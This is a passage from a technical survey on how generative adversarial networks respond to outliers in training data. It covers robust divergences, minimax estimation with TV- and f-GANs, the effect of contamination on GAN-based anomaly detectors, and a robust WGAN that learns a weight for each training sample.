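Lai, Zou and Lerman (2023), in *Robust Variational Autoencoding with Wasserstein Penalty for Novelty Detection*, prove a related result that does hold in any dimension, though for a different problem. Their model describes data with two Gaussian components, a heavier one for clean samples and a lighter one for outliers. Training pulls both towards a fixed reference Gaussian while keeping their centres at least a set distance apart. If all the Gaussians have the same covariance, a Wasserstein penalty puts the clean component exactly on the reference. A KL penalty instead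 puts the weighted average of the two centres at the reference's centre, so the outlier component displaces the clean one. For instance, with weights of 5/6 and 1/6 and centres 6 units apart, KL leaves the clean centre 1 unit from the reference. As before, the penalties differ because the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians of equal covariance grows with the distance between their centres, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance, and minimising squares gives an average.

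Neither result implies that a WGAN is robust to outliers. Image generators are large networks designed to represent distributions with many separate clusters, so they are much closer to the flexible case than to $N(\theta,1)$.

### Finite samples, limited networks and mode collapse

The derivations above assume exact averages and put no limits on the functions involved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that real training uses minibatch averages instead and restricts the generator and discriminator to neural networks. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that many analyses therefore treat GAN training as an empirical version of minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence over a limited family of distributions. Each of these changes affects how the generator treats outliers, but none reliably removes the outliers.

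A finite training set still contains outliers. In the example, about 50 of 1,000 samples equal 100. The ideal solution is worse with finite data, because the distribution that matches the training set perfectly is the training set itself, with every outlier repeated at its observed frequency. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would cause overfitting, which is one of their reasons for alternating short updates to the discriminator and generator.

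When outliers are rare, many small batches contain none. With 5 per cent contamination, only about 4 per cent of batches of 64 samples contain no outliers. With 0.1 per cent, about 94 per cent contain none, so the discriminator may go many updates without training on one, but each outlier still appears once in every pass through the data.

A generator can also produce samples that fall between the clean data and the outliers. A neural network is a continuous function of its noise input, so its output cannot go from 3 to 100 without passing through the values in between. Suppose the generator turns the top 5 per cent of a single Gaussian noise variable into outliers, and its slope never exceeds 1,000. Crossing the gap then takes a strip of noise about 0.1 wide, so roughly 1 per cent of the output falls between the two groups, where there are no data. With images, these samples would be blends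 of clean pictures and outliers.

Training time also matters, because a network tends to learn the majority first. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, observed this in a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Their training set was 95 per cent handwritten zeros and 5 per cent twos. The error on the zeros fell much faster at first, but once it was small, the twos produced larger gradients and dominated the updates. By the time training converged, after more than 4,000 passes through the data, the network reconstructed both digits equally well. Stopping after 100 or 1,000 passes left the twos poorly reconstructed, but the zeros were not yet accurate either. Shrinking the network involves the same trade-off. The timing could differ in a GAN, but the experiment shows why early stopping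 is at best a partial remedy.

GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of sample in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of an early version, in which the generator maps too many noise inputs to the same output if it trains for too long without the discriminator keeping up. A collapsed generator might well omit a small cluster of outliers, but it might just as easily omit an equally rare kind of legitimate image, because the loss penalises both omissions equally. Leaving out a separate 5 per cent of the clean data also adds 0.035 to the GAN loss. Mode collapse is therefore no substitute for a robust objective, even where it happens to remove the outliers.

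Experiments at moderate contamination show little sign that these imperfections protect the generator. Tian and colleagues trained an LSGAN on images from one category mixed with images from five other randomly chosen categories. They kept the number of wanted images fixed and computed FID against wanted test images only. As the contamination fraction rose from 0 to 50 per cent, average FID over ten runs rose from 14.0 to 30.8 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 41.0 to 73.9 on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). On CIFAR-10 photographs it rose from 53.7 to 63.8, a change about as large as the spread between runs. FID alone cannot establish that the generator produces images from the unwanted categories, but their sample grids at 50 per cent contamination show many of them. The lowest nonzero level they tried was 10 per cent, so these results are weak evidence about outliers that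 make up one image in a thousand.

### The effect on anomaly detectors

Some users train a GAN to recognise unusual images rather than to generate new ones. Such an anomaly detector learns what normal images look like and flags any that don't fit, for example in medical scans or factory inspection. Its designers often assume that the training set contains no anomalies, which somebody would have to check by hand.

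Contamination undermines the two usual ways of scoring an image. The first treats a low discriminator output as suspicious. In the running example, if the generator produces only clean data, the best discriminator scores the outliers 1 and the clean samples 0.487, so the clean samples look more suspicious. If the generator copies the outliers, every score is 1/2 and the detector can't separate outliers from clean samples. The second method measures the difference between the image and the closest one the generator can produce. A generator that has learned to make outliers can reproduce them closely, so this difference is small for outliers too.

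The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the ranking score that Xu and colleagues used for their outlier detectors. Random guessing gets 0.5. Tian and colleagues trained an LSGAN on one category of images with images from the other categories mixed in, again over ten runs, and measured the AUC of its discriminator. They also measured the AUC of two detectors that are not GANs.

| Detector and dataset | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
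|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSGAN, MNIST | 0.918 | 0.757 | 0.703 | 0.680 |
| LSGAN, Fashion-MNIST | 0.902 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| LSGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 0.929 | 0.837 | 0.786 | 0.723 |
| Deep SVDD, MNIST | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.815 | 0.770 |

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to a single point. All three methods got worse on MNIST, so the problem is not limited to adversarial training, though the GAN's accuracy fell the most. Most of that drop came with the first 10 per cent of outliers. On CIFAR-10 the GAN's accuracy was low to begin with, and it fell by about as much as it varied between runs.

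Contamination of only 1 per cent can leave an adversarially trained anomaly detector barely better than guessing. In *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019) treated each MNIST digit in turn as normal and added random examples of the other nine to its training set. ALOCC, a detector that combines reconstruction with adversarial training, had an AUC of 0.694 on clean data. With 1, 5 and 10 per cent contamination, its AUC was 0.511, 0.539 and 0.509, where guessing would give 0.5. These are averages over only three training runs, and ALOCC was the weakest of the detectors even without contamination. The AUC of an ordinary convolutional autoencoder fell more gradually, from 0.965 on clean data to 0.832 with 10 per cent contamination.

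Contamination affected Tong and colleagues' detector less, although it uses the critic of a WGAN with gradient penalty. They discarded the generator and trained the critic to distinguish the training images from copies in which they had shuffled small square patches. The detector's AUC fell only from 0.940 to 0.901 at 10 per cent contamination. One plausible reason is that shuffled images, unlike a generator's output, do not change during training to match the outliers.

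Other experiments found smaller effects. Berg, Felsberg and Ahlberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Learning of Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, tested f-AnoGAN, which trains a WGAN with gradient penalty and then a separate network that finds the noise vector for a given image. They used car photographs with other CIFAR-10 classes as anomalies, and microscope images of cells with debris as anomalies. With the best scoring rule they tried, raising the share of anomalies in the training data from zero to 2 per cent reduced the AUC from 0.54 to 0.51 on cars and from 0.78 to 0.76 on cells. The default rule's AUC was already below 0.5 on clean data, so it could not show much harm. They report no margins of error, and drops this small could be due to chance. The AUC of their own detector, which trains all its networks together, fell more on cars (0.72 to 0.64) and very little on cells (0.90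 to 0.89).

*Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that, with 1 per cent anomalies in the training data, its adversarial method stayed stable on most datasets but got significantly worse on three. The paper links the decline on one of these, Fashion-MNIST, to the similarity between the anomalies and the normal images, such as shirts among T-shirts. GAN-based detectors generally varied more from run to run than other detectors. The decline is more consistent at higher contamination levels. In *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (2022), almost every method tested on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 got worse as the number of hidden anomalies rose from zero to a fifth of the number of normal images.

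## Divergences that limit the influence of outliers

Changing the divergence that a GAN minimises can limit how far outliers move the generator, as long as the generator is too simple to copy them. Statisticians have proved this for one small task, estimating the mean or covariance of a Gaussian from contaminated data. To estimate a mean, the generator only adds a learned vector $\eta$ to Gaussian noise, $G(z)=z+\eta$, so its output distribution is always $N(\eta,I)$. The trained $\eta$ is the estimate. The data are $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions from $(1-\varepsilon)N(\theta,I)+\varepsilon Q$, with $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ and $Q$ all unknown.

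### The smallest possible error

An estimator is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error, where the worst case covers every mean $\theta$ and every contaminating distribution $Q$. Theorists usually ask only that it match this smallest error up to a constant factor. For this problem, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, give the minimax error as being of order

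$$\max\left(\sqrt{d/n},\;\varepsilon\right).$$

The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is ordinary sampling error, about 0.045 for 50,000 samples in 100 dimensions. The $\varepsilon$ term does not shrink with more data. For example, if two clean Gaussians have means 0.28 apart and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an adversary can choose a different $Q$ for each so that the two observed distributions are identical. Any estimate is then at least 0.14 away from one of the two means. Reducing the error below this limit requires extra assumptions about $Q$. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025), for example, assumes that every outlier comes from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the clean data.

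The sample mean has no worst-case limit, since one distant cluster can move it anywhere. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is better, but its error is of order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of contaminated data. If 20 per cent of the data lie far out in the direction where every coordinate is large, each coordinate's median moves by only 0.32, but in 100 dimensions the combined error is 3.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that coordinatewise estimators miss such oblique directions.

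Tukey's median takes every direction into account. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. In the example, the true mean has a depth of at least 0.4, because every hyperplane through it leaves half of the clean 80 per cent on each side. The coordinatewise median has a depth of only about 0.2, because the hyperplane through it at right angles to the diagonal has almost only outliers on its far side. Tukey's median attains the minimax rate, but even approximate algorithms for it take time exponential in $d$.

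### From Tukey's median to a GAN

Gao and colleagues found that Tukey's median is already a kind of GAN. Total variation takes every possible event into account. If only half-spaces whose boundary passes through $\eta$ count as events, minimising it becomes

$$\min_\eta\;\max_{\|u\|=1}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{u^\top(X_i-\eta)\ge0\}-\frac12\right],$$

where $\tfrac12$ is the share of $N(\eta,I)$ in any such half-space. The solution is Tukey's median. The direction $u$ acts as the discriminator and $\eta$ as the generator.

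The yes-or-no function in this formula has no useful gradient, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth one, the sigmoid $s(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$:

$$\min_\eta\;\max_{w,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(w^\top X_i+b)-\mathbb E_{x\sim N(\eta,I)}\big[s(w^\top x+b)\big].$$

This is called a TV-GAN. Its solution provably attains the minimax rate for every $Q$ if $\varepsilon$ and $d/n$ are small enough, and the user does not need to know $\varepsilon$.

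*Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) gives a short argument for why total variation limits the influence of outliers, assuming an unrestricted discriminator and unlimited data. The observed distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean Gaussian in total variation. The best-fitting Gaussian is at least as close to the observed distribution as the clean Gaussian is, so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the observed distribution. By the triangle inequality, the fitted and clean Gaussians are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Two round Gaussians that close in total variation must have nearby means. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the means are at most about 0.25 apart, in any number of dimensions and wherever the outliers lie.

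### Which discriminators work

These theorems assume that training finds the best discriminator, and gradient methods often fail to. Gao and colleagues showed this on one-dimensional data, 80 per cent from $N(1,1)$ and 20 per cent from $N(10,1)$. For each value of the generator's mean $\eta$, the discriminator has two local optima, a steep step up and a steep step down. If $\eta$ starts at the correct value of 1 and the discriminator steps up, higher values of $\eta$ score better, so the generator increases $\eta$. Once $\eta$ is large enough, a downward step would be the better discriminator and would bring $\eta$ back down. But gradient ascent cannot reach that step, because the discriminator's weight $w$ would have to cross from large positive to large negative values, so $\eta$ keeps growing. In 100 dimensions, with 20 per cent of the data centred 50 units away, the TV-GAN's average error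 was 10.6, while the sample mean's would be about 10.

The original GAN loss trained much more reliably, but it needs a discriminator with a hidden layer. Without one, $D(x)=s(w^\top x+b)$ is logistic regression, and Gao and colleagues proved that such a discriminator cannot separate two distributions with the same mean. The loss is therefore at its minimum when $\eta$ equals the sample mean. In their experiment, the clean data had a mean of 1 and a fifth of the samples came from $N(t,1)$, and the estimate stayed close to the mixture's mean, $0.8+0.2t$. (The paper swaps the two weights by mistake.) With one hidden layer, the estimate rose a little as $t$ increased and then returned to 1.

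Why does a TV-GAN manage without the hidden layer? Its objective averages $s$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1, so no sample can contribute more than 1. The original loss averages $\log s$, which has no lower limit and falls roughly in proportion to an outlier's distance. A hidden layer of bounded units restores the limit:

$$D(x)=s\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\sigma(u_j^\top x+b_j)\Big),\qquad \sum_j|w_j|\le\kappa.$$

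If $\sigma$ is another sigmoid, the sum stays between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ for every $x$. Gao and colleagues proved that this discriminator also achieves the minimax rate when $\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\varepsilon$. The result extends to elliptical distributions, including the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Deeper networks with ReLU units, which are unbounded, come within a logarithmic factor of the rate if the last hidden layer uses sigmoids. Gao and colleagues did not need to enforce the limit $\kappa$ in their experiments, and they argue that enforcing it would increase the error when outliers are far away.

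Wu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *On Minimax Optimality of GANs for Robust Mean Estimation*, extended the theorem to nearly the whole f-GAN family, using the same kind of bounded discriminator. They conclude that the choice of $f$ does not matter statistically, but their simulations show that it greatly affects training. The table gives average errors over five runs with 50,000 samples, 100 dimensions and 20 per cent contamination. The sample-mean column was calculated for this report as a comparison.

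| Distance from clean mean to outliers' mean | Sample mean | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 8.49 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.91 | 9.56 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 7.39 |

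Up to a distance of 2 units, none of the GANs improves on the sample mean, because outliers that close overlap so heavily with the clean data that the mixture looks like one slightly shifted Gaussian. At 5 units and beyond, the Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL versions do nearly as well as averaging the clean samples alone, which would give an error of about 0.05. Moderately close outliers are therefore the most harmful. Wu and colleagues attribute the large errors of the KL and TV versions to training difficulties.

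GANs are not always more accurate than other robust estimators. Gao and colleagues compared theirs with iterative filtering, which removes suspicious samples step by step and, in their tests, was given the true contamination fraction $\varepsilon$. With 20 per cent of the data centred 50 units away, the Jensen-Shannon GAN's error was 0.05 and the filter's was 0.15. With 5 per cent centred 5 units away, the GAN's error was 0.14 and the filter's was 0.05.

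### Which divergences are robust without help

For KL, the problem lies in the divergence itself, not just in training. Wang and Tan studied a Gaussian fitted by minimising the exact divergence from the observed distribution, which removes any effect of optimisation or the discriminator's architecture.

The deciding factor is how strongly the ideal discriminator reacts to an outlier. In an f-GAN its output is $f'(r)$, where $r$ is the density of the data divided by the density of the generator. At a distant outlier the generator's density is almost zero, so $r$ is enormous. Here is the output where the data are a million times denser:

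| Divergence, data first | $f'(r)$ | At $r=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12$ for $r>1$ | 0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\tfrac{2r}{r+1}$ | 0.35 |
| Reverse KL | $-1/r$ | almost 0 |
| KL | $1+\log r$ | 14.8 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $2(r-1)$ | about 2,000,000 |

For the first three, $f'$ has an upper limit. Wang and Tan proved that minimising total variation keeps the error in the mean below a constant times $\varepsilon$, for any $Q$ and any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. For Jensen-Shannon, reverse KL and a few others, their bound is a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. At 1 per cent contamination, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, ignoring constants. The square root appears because their proof bounds the divergence between observed and clean data by a multiple of $\varepsilon$, and the total variation can still be of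 order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the divergence is that size. The bounds for the covariance matrix, which they estimated together with the mean, are of the same orders.

KL and $\chi^2$ do not meet the theorem's conditions. Minimising KL with the data distribution as its first argument is maximum likelihood estimation, and outliers can shift the resulting estimate without limit. Wang and Tan also plotted the error in one dimension with 10 per cent contamination, moving the outliers from 0 to 10. The error rose and then fell almost to zero for the robust f-divergences, but kept growing for KL and $\chi^2$.

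KL is not robust here, yet Wu and colleagues proved that a KL-GAN is minimax optimal. Wang and Tan discuss the same puzzle in Gao, Yao and Zhu (2019). *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* proves the minimax rate for covariance matrices under a range of losses, including one from a divergence that is not robust when minimised exactly. Their likely explanation is the limit $\kappa$, which keeps the discriminator's raw output so close to zero that the GAN never gets near the full divergence. For small outputs, every one of these losses depends mainly on the difference between the discriminator's average over the data and its average over generated samples. Among bounded functions, the largest such difference is proportional to total variation. If this is right, much of the robustness in those theorems comes from the bounded discriminator rather than from $f$, so the minimax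 guarantee may not hold when someone changes $f$ in an ordinary GAN, whose discriminator is large and unbounded.

Wang and Tan also addressed the training problem. They built discriminators from simple piecewise-linear functions of each coordinate and products of pairs of these functions. With a suitable loss, finding the best such discriminator is a concave problem, which standard software solves reliably at every training step. Their version for total variation uses the hinge loss. Its error in the worst single entry of the mean or covariance reaches the minimax rate. For overall error, the proven contamination term is $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, so the simpler discriminator may reduce accuracy.

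They tested these methods on covariance matrices in 10 dimensions, with outliers that looked normal in each coordinate but not in combination. At 10 per cent contamination, the largest error in any entry averaged 0.10 for the hinge version, 0.07 for the Jensen-Shannon version and 0.10 for the neural-network GAN of Gao, Yao and Zhu. A classical method that estimates each pair of variables separately had an error of 0.41. The Jensen-Shannon version did better than the hinge version despite its weaker guarantee, which is possible because the guarantees concern the worst $Q$.

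### Where MMD and Wasserstein GANs fall short

A bounded discriminator isn't sufficient on its own. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can have between two distributions. The class comes from a kernel, a measure of similarity between two points. With the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the functions are bounded, and

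$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\big[k(x,x')-2k(x,y)+k(y,y')\big],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent samples from the data and $y,y'$ from the generator. An MMD-GAN minimises this quantity.

Wu and colleagues proved that for every kernel width $\sigma$, some $Q$ causes an error of order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data. Their best error bound for finite data depends on $d$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way and requires $\sigma=\sqrt d$. The $Q$ in their proof puts all the outliers at one point about $\sqrt d$ from the true mean, as far away as a typical clean sample.

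In 100 dimensions with $\sigma=10$, the formula gives an MMD of only 0.06 when a whole Gaussian shifts by one unit, because the kernel is so wide. It gives 0.08 when 10 per cent of the data is placed at a point 10 units away. Moving the fitted Gaussian towards the outliers can therefore reduce the loss, and the minimum is about 1.1 units from the true mean, slightly worse than the sample mean's error of 1. If the outliers move out to 30 units, the error falls to about 0.07, since the kernel assigns almost no similarity to points that far apart. Simulations by Wu and colleagues show the same fall at long distances, but the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ when the outliers are placed at the most harmful distance.

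The evidence against the Wasserstein GAN is weaker. In one dimension, Wu and colleagues proved that its error is of order $\varepsilon$ when all the outliers lie at one point, which agrees with the earlier example where the fitted centre depended on a median. For higher dimensions they have only simulations. To rule out problems with the critic, they minimised the Wasserstein distance directly, using a standard approximation, and the error again grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. WGANs with neural critics and a gradient penalty were not robust either. Their estimate was close to the sample mean with ReLU units and slightly better with sigmoid units.

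Wu and colleagues suspect that the critic's unbounded output causes the $\sqrt d$ growth. Finite samples may also contribute. Two independent clean samples in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 units apart, and shifting one of them by a unit at right angles to the line between them adds only 0.035 to that distance. Shifting the generator toward a distant outlier therefore barely increases its distance from the clean samples, but reduces its distance from the outlier by nearly the full shift. No one has proved whether the growth would persist with unlimited data.

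### When every sample shifts a little

Under Wasserstein contamination, samples move by at most $\delta$ on average. Shifting every sample slightly can raise the total variation distance to its maximum of 1, so a guarantee in terms of total variation may be worthless here.

For this model, Liu and Loh proved that a WGAN-based estimator reaches the minimax error, of order $\max(\sqrt{d/n},\delta)$, for both the mean and the covariance of a Gaussian. They restrict the critic to networks with a sigmoid first layer and limits on all the weights, because estimating the full Wasserstein distance from samples has an error of order $n^{-1/d}$. In 100 dimensions, that factor is still about 0.9 after 50,000 samples.

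The ordinary sample mean has the same guarantee, because if samples move by $\delta$ on average, their mean moves by at most $\delta$. The result is more valuable for the covariance. Covariance depends on squared distances, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on a few samples can make the sample covariance wrong by any amount.

Liu and Loh's simulations contaminated the data by mixing in 10 per cent outliers rather than by making small shifts. With 10,000 samples in 80 dimensions and Cauchy outliers, their estimate of the mean had an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 32.6 for the sample mean. With a Gaussian cluster of outliers, the errors were 0.49 and 3.2. Their restricted critic probably explains these results, because its output stays between $-1$ and 1, so a small fraction of outliers can change the objective only slightly. When the outliers came from a Gumbel distribution,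 which lies close to the clean data, the sample mean was more accurate in 14 of 16 combinations of sample size and dimension, although Liu and Loh describe their estimator as consistently better.

### Beyond Gaussian generators

Later work relaxes the assumption that clean data are Gaussian. *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) requires only limits on the tails or moments of the clean distribution, but still estimates summaries such as a mean or regression coefficients. *Robust Estimation for Kernel Exponential Families with Smoothed Total Variation Distances* (Kanamori, Yokoyama and Kawashima, 2024) estimates whole densities from a much richer family. It measures accuracy partly by total variation distance, which can be small even when the model reproduces a small fraction of outliers.

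These guarantees don't prevent an image generator from reproducing outliers. Wang and Tan show that the fitted distribution is within $2\varepsilon$ of the clean one, but this implies an accurate mean only because the fitted distribution is Gaussian. An image generator that copies the observed distribution exactly is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, so it satisfies the bound while producing outliers as often as they appear in the training data. A more robust $f$ or a bounded discriminator doesn't change this. Wu and colleagues prove that their f-GAN objective, with its restricted discriminator, is never negative and equals zero when the generated and observed distributions match, so copying the outliers is still optimal for a generator flexible enough to do it.

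## Learning a weight for each training sample

A flexible generator copies outliers because the loss weights every training sample equally. The robust WGAN of Balaji and colleagues adds a third network, $W$, that gives each training sample its own weight of zero or more. The critic then compares the generator's output with the weighted data, so an outlier with weight 0 has no effect on training.

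### The objective

The method loosens the marginal constraint. The transport plan may start from any distribution $\tilde p$ close to the observed one, and the robust distance is the smallest Wasserstein distance from any such $\tilde p$ to the generator's distribution. "Close" means that the f-divergence of $\tilde p$ from $p_{\text{data}}$ with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, half the Pearson $\chi^2$, is at most a budget $\rho$. Writing $\tilde p(x)=W(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$ turns the choice of a distribution into a choice of weights:

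$$\min_{W,G}\;\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[W(x)D(x)]-\mathbb E_z[D(G(z))]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[W(x)]=1,\qquad \mathbb E[(W(x)-1)^2]\le2\rho,\qquad W(x)\ge0.$$

The weights must average 1 so that the weighted data remain a probability distribution, and the budget $\rho$ limits how uneven the weights can be. When $\rho=0$, every weight is 1 and the game is an ordinary WGAN.

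Balaji and colleagues derived this form after a GAN built on an earlier dual of unbalanced transport failed to converge. They also give a version with a separate weight for each training image. Finding those weights requires solving a constrained optimisation problem with one unknown per image, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. The weight network avoids this by computing each weight from the image itself, using only four convolutional layers.

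### One training step

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each step starts with 128 training images and 128 noise vectors. The weight network processes the training images. Its last layer is meant to replace negative outputs with zero, and the algorithm rescales the results so that they average 1 over the batch. It then computes

$$L=\frac1{128}\sum_i W(x_i)D(x_i)-\frac1{128}\sum_i D(G(z_i))+\lambda\max\Big(\frac1{128}\sum_i(W(x_i)-1)^2-2\rho,\;0\Big),$$

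with $\lambda=1000$. The last term is zero while the weights stay within the budget and rises steeply once they exceed it.

The critic takes one gradient step to increase $L$, subject to the usual gradient penalty. On every fifth step, the weight network and the generator each take a gradient step to decrease $L$. (The printed pseudocode divides the weights by their sum, which would make their mean 1/128, and gives the gradient penalty the wrong sign. Both look like misprints.) The weights do not appear in the generator's term of the loss, so they affect the generator only through the critic.

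### Which samples lose weight

The critic learns to score real samples above generated ones, so it gives low scores to real samples that resemble the generator's output and high scores to those far from anything the generator produces. For a fixed critic, the weight network can reduce $L$ only by lowering the weighted average score of the real samples. It does this by moving weight from high-scoring samples to low-scoring ones, so the samples least like the generator's output lose the most weight.

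With the critic fixed, the best weights have an explicit formula:

$$W(x)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{D(x)-c}{\tau}\Big),$$

where the constants $c$ and $\tau>0$ make the mean weight 1 and use up the budget. The weight falls in a straight line as the score rises, and stops at zero. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) includes the same rule as a special case in training an anomaly detector, with each image's loss in place of the critic's score. In the robust WGAN the network has to learn an approximation to it while the critic keeps changing.

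A low weight therefore means that a sample is hard for the current generator to produce, which is how Balaji and colleagues describe the weights. Early in training, when the generator produces nothing realistic, a low weight may have little to do with whether the sample is an outlier. The budget limits this problem by capping the share of the data that can have weight 0 at any one time.

### Choosing the budget

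Suppose the weights are ideal: 0 on every outlier and the same value on every clean sample. The clean samples make up a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, so a mean of 1 requires each to have weight $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The unevenness of these weights is

$$\mathbb E[(W-1)^2]=\varepsilon\cdot1+(1-\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Setting this equal to $2\rho$ gives

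$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 0.026 for 5 per cent contamination and 0.125 for 20 per cent. (One intermediate line in the derivation by Balaji and colleagues lacks the factor of ½, but their final formula has it.)

The earlier example, with 5 per cent of the data at 100 and a generator that already produces $N(0,1)$, shows what a smaller budget does. If all clean samples share one weight, the budget determines how far the outliers' weight can fall:

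| $\rho$ | Weight of each outlier | Outliers' share after weighting | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger budget than this allows the weights to discard clean data. With $\rho=0.1$, they can remove a sixth of the dataset. If only 5 per cent of the dataset is contaminated, they could remove all of the contamination and nearly 12 per cent of the dataset in clean samples that are hard for the generator to reproduce.

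Users rarely know $\varepsilon$. Balaji and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ by performance on a validation set, which would have to be clean. If no clean set is available, they suggest plotting the robust distance against $\rho$ and looking for the bend where a steep fall turns into a gradual one. They demonstrate this on two fixed sets of points, each a mixture of four Gaussians, with 5 per cent outliers added to one set. In a GAN, the generator also changes with $\rho$, so drawing the curve could mean training a model for each value.

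### The bound on the robust distance

Balaji and colleagues prove that outliers cannot inflate the robust distance much. As before, $k\ge1$ measures how far away the outliers are, through $W(Q,P)=k\,W(P,p_G)$. (Here $W$ with two arguments is the Wasserstein distance.) Then

$$W^{\text{rob}}_\rho(p_{\text{data}},p_G)\le\max\Big(1,\;1+k\varepsilon-k\sqrt{2\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\Big)\,W(P,p_G).$$

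The proof considers weightings that change the outliers' share of the data from $\varepsilon$ to $\beta$. The budget allows any $\beta$ for which $(\beta-\varepsilon)^2\le2\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The distance from the clean part to the generator's distribution is $W(P,p_G)$, and by the triangle inequality the distance from the outliers is at most $k+1$ times as large. Weighting these distances by $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ gives a total of at most $(1+\beta k)\,W(P,p_G)$, and the smallest allowed $\beta$ gives the bound.

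With $\rho=\varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))$, the square root equals $\varepsilon$, the two terms in $k$ cancel and the factor is 1. The robust distance then cannot exceed the distance between the clean data and the generator's output, however far away the outliers are. For outliers with $k=100$ at 5 per cent contamination, the factor is 6 with $\rho=0$, 2.9 with $\rho=0.01$ and 1 with $\rho=0.026$.

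Even with the bound, the robust distance can be too small to distinguish a generator that ignores outliers from one that reproduces them. With the recommended $\rho$, the distance is zero for a generator that produces only clean data, as it should be. But it is also zero for a generator that copies the contaminated data exactly, because equal weights are always within the budget, and for one that keeps every outlier and leaves out an equally large group of clean samples.

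Any success in avoiding outliers must therefore come from how training proceeds. Plausibly, the generator learns the majority of the data first, as the autoencoder trained on zeros and twos did. The outliers then have the highest critic scores, so their weights fall, and scoring them highly no longer improves the critic's objective. Training then does little to make the generator reproduce them. Nobody has proved that training works this way. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* finds the same gap in the theory of its own robust objective, and concludes that explaining the good results would require examining the optimisation procedure.

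### Other GAN losses and small batches

The same weights work with other losses, since only the term for real samples changes. In the original GAN loss, it becomes $\mathbb E[W(x)\log D(x)]$. The best discriminator is then

$$D^*(x)=\frac{W(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)}{W(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)},$$

and the game minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weighted data and the generator's output. An outlier that the generator never produces scores 1, the maximum, so it is among the first to lose weight. Its distance from the clean data makes no difference here, whereas in the WGAN a more distant outlier scores higher.

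For the hinge loss, the critic maximises

$$-\mathbb E[W(x)\max(1-D(x),0)]-\mathbb E_z[\max(1+D(G(z)),0)].$$

(The formula printed by Balaji and colleagues lacks the minus signs, and without them the critic could increase its value without limit.) Real samples that score above 1 contribute zero to this loss, so the weights can't distinguish an extreme outlier from a clean image if both score above 1.

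Small batches cause problems for all of these losses. When Balaji and colleagues used the method to adapt image classifiers from synthetic pictures to real ones, memory limits held their batches to about 28 images, and the weight network gave poor results. They went back to storing one weight per image and recalculated all the weights every 500 steps.

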